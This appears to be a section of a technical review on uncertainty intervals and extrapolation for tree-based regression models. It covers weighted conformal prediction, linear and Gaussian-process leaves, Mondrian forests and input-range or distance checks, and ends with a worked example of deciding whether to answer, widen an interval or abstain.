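*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of the total variation distances between the distribution of each calibration row and that of the new row. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. After a mild shift, the distances are small and little coverage can be lost. Buildings with at most 25% glazing and buildings with 40% do not overlap, so with ordinary equal weights the bound does not rule out zero coverage.

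Tuning on old data has the same weakness as calibrating on it. Lawal and colleagues compared how much tuning improved results on old validation rows with how much it improved them on the test rows. The rank correlation was 0.33 on random splits, 0.40 under the soft shift and 0.04 under the hard shift, so knowing which setting works best below 25% glazing is practically no help in choosing one for 40%.

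### Weighted conformal prediction

If the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and target does not, reweighting the calibration rows can correct for the change. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each row by how common such an input is in the new data relative to the old data. If villas are four times as common among the new houses, each villa in the calibration set gets a weight of 4.

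The method then looks for the error below which 95% of the total weight lies. The new input also has a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. If w is the new input's weight and S is the sum of the calibration weights, the interval is finite only if

S / (S + w) ≥ 0.95

or, equivalently, if S is at least 19 times w. With 200 calibration rows of weight 1 and a new input of weight 4, the share is 200/204, or 98%, and the interval is finite. If the calibration rows have a weight of only 0.1 each and the new input has a weight of 5, the share is 20/25, or 80%, and the interval is infinite. With equal weights, the rule gives the minimum of 19 calibration sales found above.

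Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using linear regression and a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test values without a shift and 82.2% after they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs. With the exact weights, coverage was 90.8%, but it varied more from trial to trial because a few rows had most of the weight. The usual measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If ten of 100 calibration rows have a weight of 10 and the other ninety have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 12.

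In practice the weights are unknown, so the weighted CQR in the benchmark estimates them with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. An input with an 80% probability of being new has odds of 4 to 1 and gets a weight proportional to 4. Training the classifier requires a batch of new inputs in advance, but not their targets.

Lawal and colleagues say the method abstains when its interval is infinite, which none of the other 11 methods could do. On the five datasets where the hard shift is an extrapolation, it abstained on 98% of the new inputs, including every building with 40% glazing and every fast yacht. They consider this the right response because the calibration data contain no information about errors on such inputs.

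Abstention is an imperfect safeguard. On the concrete data, the method gave finite intervals for 3% of the new inputs, about eight per run, and these covered only 0.67 of the targets. The method estimated finite weights, although the true ratio is infinite for concrete older than any in the training data.

Under the soft shift, weighted CQR had better coverage than ordinary CQR, but it abstained on 76% of the yachts, 54% of the buildings and 26% of the concrete samples, where the effective sample sizes were 7, 12 and 38. On the four larger datasets, where the effective sample size was above 120, it abstained on at most 1% of inputs. Better weights would not have reduced the abstentions, because on the six datasets where the exact weights for this artificial shift are known, the method abstained on 28% of inputs using them and 26% using the estimated weights.

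Weights also cannot correct a change in the relation between the inputs and the target. For engines with a new fault, the method still returned finite intervals for 63% of the inputs. These intervals covered 97% of the targets, but no theorem guaranteed that coverage.

### Accurate predictions, narrow intervals

Trees predicted more accurately than the neural networks under the hard shift, so the benchmark gives no general reason to prefer other models. The trees' coverage was low because their intervals stayed narrow while their errors grew. Across all methods and datasets, coverage fell more when point error grew more from the random split to the hard shift (rank correlation 0.74).

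Judging by coverage alone favors very wide intervals, so Lawal and colleagues also ranked the methods by the Winkler score. For a 95% interval, this score is the interval's width plus, if the target lies outside, 40 times its distance from the nearer end. An interval that is 10 wide and misses by 1 scores 50, worse than one that is 40 wide and contains the target. Under the hard shift, a tree method had the best score on four of the seven datasets: split conformal prediction on concrete, CQR on ship turbines, and the quantile forest on engines and air quality. A statistical test showed no systematic difference between the 11 methods that always return an interval (p = 0.63), but with only seven datasets it could easily miss a real one.

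The two Gaussian-process methods had the highest coverage among those 11, at 0.70 and 0.75, but their intervals spanned more than half of the target's range on average. On the ship data, the default Gaussian process covered every target, but its intervals were twice as wide as the target's range. Coverage fell to 0.80 after tuning on old data selected a different kernel. On the heating-load data, a similar change of kernel raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48. A user could not have known in advance whether tuning would raise or lower coverage.

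Every method did better on the two datasets whose shift is not mainly an extrapolation. Average coverage across the 11 methods was 0.81 on those two and 0.46 on the other five. In one run on the air-quality data, CQR covered between 0.86 and 0.93 of the targets in each month from December to March, while the Gaussian process covered between 0.69 and 0.74.

Under the hard shift, interval width was a poorer guide to error for the tree models than for the neural networks. The median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65 for the group of neural networks, so their widest intervals tended to belong to their worst predictions. It was about 0.22 for the two tree quantile methods and zero for split conformal prediction, which has a constant width. A few measurements from the new conditions might therefore be enough to rescale the networks' intervals, but rescaling a constant width can't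 show which predictions are the worst.

### Tree ensembles with an epistemic term

None of the six tree methods in the benchmark was an ensemble with a separate epistemic term, so the benchmark does not show how ensembles of boosted models or BART would have performed.

Some conformal methods include such a term. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) proposes two versions of CQR that use disagreement between bootstrapped quantile models, which a random forest provides without extra training. One version widens the band more where the models disagree more. The other takes a calibrated percentile of the models' estimates. Both keep the coverage guarantee for exchangeable data.

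Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, scale the two parts separately:

prediction ± (γ₁ · aleatoric + γ₂ · epistemic)

For each ratio of γ₂ to γ₁ on a grid, the method finds the smallest γ₁ whose intervals cover enough calibration rows, then keeps the ratio with the lowest pinball loss. On house prices from Ames, Iowa, the epistemic part was about 3% of the aleatoric part when the models used two features. With all 80 features it was almost eight times as large, and with all 80 features but a fifth of the rows it was 250 times as large.

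Azizi and colleagues ran simulations with 5,000 rows and a target coverage of 0.90. Intervals that included only aleatoric uncertainty had too little coverage where data were sparse or absent, while intervals that also included epistemic uncertainty stayed close to 0.90. They choose the base model from quantile forests, quantile XGBoost and an additive model of smooth curves. Only the additive model can continue a trend beyond the training data, so the result may not carry over to an ensemble made only of trees. They also used 17 real datasets, but split them at random, which doesn't test a shift.

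The y = 2x example suggests that intervals from trees alone would fail when conditions shift, because the epistemic standard deviation is 0.29 at both x = 9.8 and x = 20. With γ₁ = 1 and an aleatoric part of ±1.96, γ₂ would have to be about 64 for the interval at x = 20 to reach the true mean. The same γ₂ would widen the interval at x = 9.8 to ±20.6, where ±2 is enough. Calibration on familiar data would not choose such a large factor.

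Wang and colleagues tested prediction intervals under a shift in the features, using two tree models. One was XBART, a faster way of fitting BART, which has an epistemic term. The other was a random forest with intervals from the jackknife+, which retrains the model without each row in turn and uses the errors on the omitted rows. The 200 training rows had ten normally distributed features. In the 200 test rows, the features had a standard deviation 1.5 times as large, so about half the rows lay outside the training range on at least one feature. The target coverage was 0.90.

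| True function | XBART, inside the range | XBART, outside | Jackknife+ forest, inside | Jackknife+ forest, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in all ten features | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Square root and sine of a distance | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Sine, square and product | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Largest of three features | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The last function was probably affected least because it depends on only three of the ten features, so many test rows were outside the range only on a feature that didn't affect the outcome. For the linear function, XBART's average interval was 5.57 wide inside the range and 5.68 outside it, although its point error rose by almost 80%. Most of BART's interval width comes from the residual variance, which is the same everywhere.

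When Wang and colleagues increased the training table from 50 to 500 rows, the coverage of both methods outside the training range fell substantially.

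## How can a tree model be made to extrapolate, or to admit that it cannot?

Adding training data from the same range does not help a tree model predict beyond that range. Some methods replace the constant in each leaf with a line or a Gaussian process, others transform the target, and Mondrian forests let a distant input branch off from the tree. Another option is to keep the model as it is and check whether each input lies within the training domain before using its prediction. Any prediction beyond the data assumes something about how the function continues there, and that assumption can't be tested on the training data.

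### Lines in the leaves

A linear model tree fits a line to the rows in each leaf, so its prediction can follow a trend past the last row. Suppose again that y = 2x plus noise with variance 1, with 100 training rows spaced evenly between 0 and 10. A tree with a single leaf predicts about 40 at x = 20, the correct mean, with a standard error of 0.5. If the last leaf covers only the ten rows between 9 and 10, the standard error is 1.1 for its slope and 11.6 for its prediction at x = 20. Small leaves help a tree follow a curve inside the data but make its extrapolation unreliable.

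Such lines can predict very badly even when the training and test rows come from a random split of the same data. Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT*, compared several tree methods on 20 randomly split datasets. On a table with 372 rows and 105 features, a linear model tree that Friedman proposed in 1979 had a mean squared error 116 times that of the best method. They traced the error to one node, where a test row had a feature value outside the range of the node's training rows and the line produced an absurd prediction.

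Their own method, PILOT, chooses among five fits at each node: a constant, a line, two constants, a line with a bend, or two separate lines. Each fit uses one feature. The choice depends on the Bayesian information criterion,

n · log(RSS/n) + v · log(n)

where n is the number of rows in the node, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and v is 1, 2, 5, 5 and 7 for the five fits. In a node with 100 rows, a line must lower the RSS by at least 4.5% to beat a constant, and two separate lines must lower it by another 21% to beat a single line. The next fit on the path works on the residuals, and the prediction is the sum of all the fits along the path.

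PILOT then limits its lines with two rules:

- If the training targets run from m − B to m + B, it clips every prediction to the range from m − 3B to m + 3B.
- At each node, it replaces a feature value outside the node's training range with the nearest end of that range.

With y = 2x and targets from 0 to 20, clipping alone would allow predictions of up to 40. Replacing the feature value restricts them much more. At x = 20, PILOT uses x = 10, the largest training value, and predicts about 20, as an ordinary tree does. It therefore has the accuracy of linear leaves inside the training range but does not extrapolate.

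The caution helped on the 20 datasets. PILOT's mean squared error was on average 1.18 times that of the best method on each dataset, compared with 2.09 for an ordinary regression tree and 8.08 for Friedman's tree. Without the one dataset on which it did badly, Friedman's tree would have averaged 2.06. PILOT predicts a single number without a variance, so a user who wants intervals needs to add another method.

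*Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* fits a linear regression in each leaf of a random forest and lets it extrapolate. It also draws each split threshold from a normal distribution centred halfway between two neighbouring rows, with half the gap equal to five standard deviations in most of the experiments. Between houses of 1,800 and 2,000 square feet, the threshold then has a mean of 1,900 and a standard deviation of 20, so a house of 1,850 square feet still lands in the lower leaf in 99% of the trees. The random thresholds therefore smooth the steps only near the middle of a gap. The forest normally returns the median of the trees' predictions, because one extreme prediction could distort the mean.

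The method assumes that the trend at the edge of the data continues, as many physical and chemical trends do. Its test on real data used the water solubility of 1,290 compounds. In each of ten random splits, an anomaly detector marked 65 to 85 test compounds as the extrapolation area.

| Method | Mean absolute error, familiar compounds | Mean absolute error, extrapolation area |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic threshold model trees | 0.425 | 0.631 |
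| Random forest | 0.433 | 0.657 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.405 | 0.630 |
| Support vector regression | 0.381 | 0.653 |
| Linear regression | 0.453 | 0.747 |

The differences among the four nonlinear methods in the extrapolation area were not significant, and extremely randomised trees, which have constant leaves, did as well as the new method. Unusual compounds do not necessarily have unusual solubility, so a constant prediction was often good enough. The new method did clearly better on the least soluble compound, a polychlorinated biphenyl. Solubility falls steadily with the number of chlorine atoms in this family, and the training data contained 40 members of the family, none as insoluble as this one.

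### Trees that set the parameters of a forecasting model

When the rows follow each other in time, a leaf can hold a growth rate instead of a value. März and Rasul (2024), in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees*, use LightGBM to predict the parameters of a classical forecasting model, such as the autoregressive model

yₜ = θ₁(x) · yₜ₋₁ + θ₂(x) · yₜ₋₂ + …

in which each coefficient θ is the output of boosted trees and x holds features such as the month or the type of shop. If a shop's yearly sales stand at 400 and the trees output a single coefficient of 1.05, the forecasts are 420, 441 and, after ten years, 652. The coefficient is as constant as any leaf value, but the forecast passes the highest sales in the training data because the formula multiplies it by the latest value.

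Training works as in ordinary boosting, except that the gradient passes through the forecasting formula. With squared error, the gradient for θ₁ is proportional to the forecast error times yₜ₋₁. Each round fits a separate tree for each coefficient.

The benefit was clearest in 645 yearly series dominated by trends. März and Rasul divided each method's absolute error by that of exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent values more weight, fitted separately to each series. The ratio was 4.16 for plain LightGBM, 1.87 for LightGBM with past values as features, and 1.20 for trees that set the parameters of exponential smoothing with a linear trend. This last method removed most of plain LightGBM's excess error, but exponential smoothing without trees was still more accurate on average.

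How well the trees extrapolate depends on the chosen formula. On 366 monthly tourism series, trees that set the parameters of a model with multiplicative seasonality had a mean percentage error of 28.6%, compared with 22.5% for the autoregressive version. März and Rasul attribute this to seasonal patterns that did not fit the formula. Small errors in a coefficient also compound. If the trees output 1.10 instead of 1.05, the ten-year forecast is 1,037 instead of 652.

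The experiments cover only point forecasts. For a normal distribution, März and Rasul suggest taking the mean from the autoregressive formula and log σ directly from the trees. The one-step noise level would then stay constant beyond the training range, as in NGBoost, while the mean keeps rising.

### Changing the target

The simplest way to extrapolate with an ordinary tree model is to train it on a quantity without a trend. One can fit a line first, train the trees on the residuals and add the line back to their predictions. Regression-enhanced random forests, the method behind the corn-yield study by Zhang and colleagues, combine a penalised linear regression and a forest in this way. If y is 2x plus noise, the residuals are only noise, so the trees predict about 0 everywhere and the sum at x = 20 is about 40.

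The form chosen for the trend affects extrapolation more than the trees fitted afterwards. In the example, the true function is straight, and a cubic polynomial fits the 100 rows about as well as a line. But at x = 20 the cubic's prediction has a standard error of 17, compared with 0.5 for the line. If the true function levelled off at x = 10, the line's prediction at x = 20 would be wrong, and its standard error would still be 0.5.

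März and Rasul tested a version of LightGBM that removes trend and seasonality with a cubic polynomial before training. With one model per series, its mean percentage error was higher than that of plain LightGBM on three of four datasets: 3.8% against 3.1% on airline passengers, 6.2% against 3.1% on Australian electricity demand, and 10.7% against 9.2% on retail turnover. On tourism it was lower, at 30.5% against 31.8%. Removing a trend before training is therefore not a safe default, although LightGBM can also fit linear functions in its leaves, so the plain model may already have followed part of the trend.

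Training on a ratio is another way to remove a trend. The six houses sold for between $157 and $190 per square foot, and the two largest averaged $186. A tree trained on price per square foot would therefore value a 10,000-square-foot house at $1.86 million, whereas a tree trained on prices returns $390,000. Using the ratio assumes that price is proportional to area, which may be just as wrong for a building that large.

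Dividing the target by x also changes the noise. In the example, y/x has a noise standard deviation of 1/x, which is 0.1 at x = 10 and 10 at x = 0.1. A model that learns this noise would predict a standard deviation of 0.1 · 20 = 2 for y at x = 20, twice the true value. The interval widens with x because the prediction is multiplied by x, so the extra width doesn't reflect how far the input is from the data.

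### Gaussian processes in the leaves

A line continues with the same confidence however far the input is, unless the model also tracks the uncertainty of its slope. A Gaussian process gives a variance that rises with distance. Because standard BART intervals are too narrow beyond the data, Wang and colleagues fit a BART model as usual and change only its predictions. If an input lies outside the range of a leaf's training rows, they replace the leaf's constant with a draw from a Gaussian process fitted to the residuals in that leaf. To keep outliers from stretching the range, they base it on 95% quantiles. The kernel is

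k(x, x′) = τ · exp(−0.1 · Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / (2δᵢ²))

where δᵢ is the range of feature i within the leaf and τ is the variance of the targets divided by the number of trees. The sum runs only over features that the tree used on the path to the leaf and that have test inputs outside the leaf's range, so a useless column has little effect.

Distance is therefore measured in units of the leaf's width. The correlation between two inputs is 0.95 when they are one width apart, 0.29 at five widths and 0.007 at ten. Close to the data, the process can continue a trend in the residuals. Far away, it returns to the leaf's constant with variance τ, and over all trees these variances sum to at most the variance of the training targets. For y = 2x, the target variance is about 34, so the interval cannot be much wider than ±12. At x = 1,000, it still misses the true value by almost 2,000.

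Their ten-feature test, described in the previous section, compared XBART with and without the Gaussian processes. The figures are for test rows outside the training range, with a target coverage of 0.90.

| True function | Coverage, constant leaves | Coverage, Gaussian-process leaves | Width, constant | Width, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in all ten features | 0.58 | 0.82 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
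| Square root and sine of a distance | 0.30 | 0.47 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| Sine, square and product | 0.62 | 0.71 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Largest of three features | 0.77 | 0.87 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as nearly the desired coverage, which is accurate for the last function but overstated for the second. Part of the gain comes from better predictions. For the linear function, the root mean squared error fell by 29%, from 3.53 to 2.51, while the intervals widened by 18%. As the training set grew, coverage for the linear function also stayed close to 0.90 with Gaussian processes but fell with ordinary XBART. Adding Gaussian processes does not lengthen training, but it slows prediction.

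They also applied the idea to medical-style questions about the effect of a treatment, where some kinds of patient are always treated and others never. In simulations with 500 patients whose treatment effects differed, coverage of the individual effects rose only from 0.76 to 0.77 in one setting and from 0.76 to 0.79 in another. The gain may be small because the Gaussian process in each leaf can learn only from the region with both treated and untreated patients.

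The Bayesian oblique tree of Andonovikj and colleagues, published in January 2026, keeps the constants as well and adds a gate that decides how much the Gaussian process counts. For each leaf, the gate computes the Mahalanobis distance d between the input and the centre of the leaf's training rows. The weight of the Gaussian process is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − c)/T))

where c is the distance at which the weight reaches one half and T sets how sharply it changes. With c = 5 and T = 1, the weight is 0.12 at d = 3 and 0.95 at d = 8. The leaf's prediction is (1 − w) times its average target plus w times the Gaussian process's mean, and its variance combines the two variances in the same way.

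On 20 public datasets with random folds, adding the gate lowered the tree's error on 14, raised it on five and left it unchanged on one. The error fell most on auction data, from 9.9% to 7.7% of the largest target, and rose most on diamond prices, from 5.0% to 5.8%. These results somewhat favour the gate, because Andonovikj and colleagues chose between two kernels for each fold by the error on its test rows. In their artificial test with a linear function of three features, the errors beyond the training range were much smaller with the gate, and the predicted uncertainty rose with each step away from the data. They did not measure how often intervals contained the true values.

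The gate has two weak points. Inside the leaf's range, w is close to zero, so the predicted variance is close to that of the constant, which is a small fixed number rather than the noise level of the targets. The tree's intervals for ordinary houses would then be far too narrow, even if those for the windmill were sensible. The second problem is that distance grows with the number of features, with a typical training row at a distance of about the square root of that number. With 20 features this is 4.5, the lower end of the paper's recommended range for c, so the Gaussian process would take over for many familiar rows. The automatic setting avoids this by setting c to the 99th percentile of the training rows' distances, but it still relies on a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate in a leaf with few rows.

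### Mondrian forests

A Mondrian tree can send a distant input into a leaf of its own. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues grow such a tree without looking at the targets. Each node's box is the smallest one that encloses its training rows. The tree grows in imaginary time, and each node waits a random time before it splits. The wait follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 divided by the sum of the box's side lengths, so large boxes tend to split early. The tree then picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to the length of the box's side along that feature, and picks the threshold uniformly along that side.

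Now suppose that a new input lies outside the box, and call the distance it lies outside, added up over all features, η. If the box had included the input, its sides would have been longer by η in total, and a split could have landed in the added part. If the node waited for a time Δ, the probability of such a split is

1 − exp(−Δ · η)

When it occurs, the input branches off into a new leaf.

In the example y = 2x, one would first rescale x to the range from 0 to 1, so the sides of the first box add up to 1. If the first node's waiting time is 1, the probability of branching off there is 10% at x = 11, 63% at x = 20 and practically 100% at x = 1,000. An input that does not branch off goes on to the next node. That node's box is smaller, so the input is further outside it and the probability rises again.

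An input that branches off gets the estimate of the node above it. Each node's mean is normally distributed around its parent's mean, and the root's mean is normally distributed around a prior mean, so an input that branches off early gets a prediction close to the prior with a large variance. The tree's prediction is a mixture over all the points where the input might branch off, weighted by their probabilities, and its variance follows from the law of total variance.

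Suppose that in a Mondrian tree an input at x = 20 has a 63% probability of branching off at the first node, where the mean is 10 and the variance 35, and a 37% probability of reaching the last leaf, where the mean is 19.4 and the variance 1. The mixture has a mean of 13.5 and a standard deviation of 6.6. Treating the mixture as normal gives a 95% interval from about 1 to 26. An ordinary tree ensemble gave 19.4 ± 2.0. The Mondrian tree is much less certain, as it should be, but its interval still excludes the true mean of 40. Its prediction is also further from 40 than the ensemble's because it has moved back towards the average.

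The same rule covers gaps in the training data. If the rows lie between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10, an input at 5 is inside the first box, which spans 0 to 10. After a split in the gap, the input lies outside both smaller boxes, so it can branch off there. This works even if both sides have the same target, in which case ordinary trees would all make the same prediction.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the forests estimated uncertainty better than random forests and extremely randomised trees when the test inputs came from a different distribution. However, the method is as likely to split on a useless column as on an important one with the same range, so an input with an extreme value in a useless column branches off even when its target is easy to predict. It also uses a single noise variance for the whole table.

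### Lines and a novelty score in one forest

*Advanced Uncertainty Quantification and Novelty Detection for Random Forest Models* (Merilinna, 2023) presents MACAU, which fits a Bayesian linear regression in each leaf of a trained LightGBM random forest, using only the features on the path to that leaf. It treats each tree's leaf model as an ensemble member and uses the law of total variance to split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Outside the training data, leaf models with different slopes give increasingly different predictions, so the epistemic part grows with distance.

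Merilinna also scores how unusual an input is by its Mahalanobis distance to the training rows in each leaf. MACAU converts the distances to a common scale for each tree and averages them. One version uses all features, and another uses only those on the path to the leaf.

In the first test, the target was a wave with a rising trend over one feature, and the outsiders lay beyond the training range. The second test used ten artificial features, five of them relevant, and the third used the eight features of the California housing data. In both of these tests, Merilinna split the rows at the middle of one feature, trained on one half, treated the other half as outsiders, and repeated this for both halves of every feature. The table gives the AUROC.

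| Score | One feature | Ten artificial features | California housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, spread of the trees | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| CatBoost, epistemic | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MACAU with lines, epistemic | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Leaf distance, features on the path | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Leaf distance, all features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Isolation forest (an anomaly detector) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

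The lines in the leaves made the epistemic estimate useful with a single feature, but barely better than chance with several. A feature that no path uses has no slope in any leaf, so shifting it doesn't change the predictions. The distance over all features detected points outside the training domain far better. But every such point in the housing test lies beyond the training range on the feature used to divide the data, so a simple range check, which Merilinna did not include, would flag practically all of them.

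The lines did improve the predicted distributions on data without a shift. On California housing, the CRPS was 0.40 with lines and 0.43 without, compared with 0.46 for CatBoost and 0.48 for NGBoost, all with default settings. On the artificial data, where the true relation was linear, MACAU scored 20.4 with lines and 32.9 without, but a plain linear regression with conformal intervals scored 5.99.

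### A check beside the model

The distance in MACAU doesn't depend on the forest's predictions, so the same kind of check can be used with any tree model. The check that needs the least computation compares each feature with its smallest and largest training values. It flags exactly the inputs for which a tree model returns its prediction at the edge of the training range, and it shows which feature is out of range.

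A range check also flags some ordinary inputs. If a feature has no ties, a new row from the same source as the training data falls outside the range of n training rows with probability 2/(n + 1). With ten independent features and 200 training rows, about 10% of such new rows fall outside the range on at least one feature. With 10,000 training rows, about 0.2% do. It is therefore better to record how far outside the range an input lies, as a share of the training range, than to flag every input that falls outside it.

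Distance checks can also detect gaps in the training data and new combinations of feature values. The Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, but it assumes that the data form a single elliptical cloud. An input in the gap between small and large houses is close to the mean, so it looks ordinary. The average distance to the ten nearest training rows handles gaps, but it depends on how the features are scaled and gives irrelevant features full weight. Both measures did at least as well as the tree ensembles at distinguishing red wines from white ones, without using the target.

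Environmental scientists often train a model on a few hundred field sites and then predict a whole map. Meyer and Pebesma proposed the "area of applicability" for this case in 2021. They standardise the features, multiply each by its importance in the model, and divide the distance from a new input to its nearest training row by the average distance between training rows. The input is inside the area if this ratio is no higher than is usual for training rows, whose own distances are measured to the nearest row in a different cross-validation fold. Inside the area, the cross-validation error is a reasonable guide to the error on the map.

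In the example with x between 0 and 10, the average distance between rows is 3.3. The point x = 20 is 10 units from the nearest row, so its index is 10/3.3, or about 3, compared with about 0.03 for a familiar row. The limit depends on the folds. With random folds it is close to 0.03, and the area ends just beyond x = 10. With five folds that each cover a block of 2 units, the rows at the ends of the data are up to 2 units from any other fold, so the limit rises to almost 0.6 and the area extends to almost x = 12. The larger area is consistent with the cross-validation error, which for such blocks includes the errors of short extrapolations.

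The importance weights solve the problem of useless columns, but they also give zero weight to any column that is constant in the table. If every house in the table has mains water, the model never splits on that column, so lacking mains water would not put a new house outside the area.

### One new input, step by step

The tree ensemble from the earlier example, trained on y = 2x between 0 and 10, predicts 19.4 ± 2.0 at x = 20.

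1. Compare the input with the training range. The value is 10 above the largest training value, which is the whole width of the training range. The prediction is therefore the one for the edge. With several features, this step would miss a gap or a large house with a garden when only small ones have gardens.
2. Measure the distance to the ten nearest training rows. It averages 10.5, against 0.25 for a row in the middle of the data and 0.5 for one at the edge. This step would miss a change in the relation between x and y, such as a rise in interest rates. It can also raise an alarm about a feature that has no effect on the target.
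3. Choose whether to answer, widen the interval or refuse.

If both checks are normal and the model's interval has the right coverage on held-out rows, we can use that interval. Using it is also reasonable at x = 10.1, which is outside the training range by 1% of the range's width, because the ensemble's interval still contains about 90% of new targets there.

Widening the interval outside the training domain requires knowledge that is not in the training data. Suppose an engineer can vouch that y never falls as x rises and gains at most 3 per unit of x. The interval at the edge of the training data, x = 10, runs from 17.3 to 21.4. At x = 11 the upper end moves to 24.4, and the interval contains more than 99% of new targets, compared with 28% without widening. At x = 20 the interval runs from 17.3 to 51.4. It contains the true mean of 40, but it is wider than the range of the training targets.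 If the engineer is wrong and the slope doubles beyond x = 10, the true mean at x = 20 is 60, which is outside the widened interval.

Without such knowledge, the sensible output at x = 20 is a refusal, and weighted conformal prediction would give the equivalent, an infinite interval. A refusal can discard a good prediction, since 19.4 would be almost right if the function levelled off at x = 10. One measured target near x = 20 would show whether it did, because the two possibilities differ by 20 there and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.
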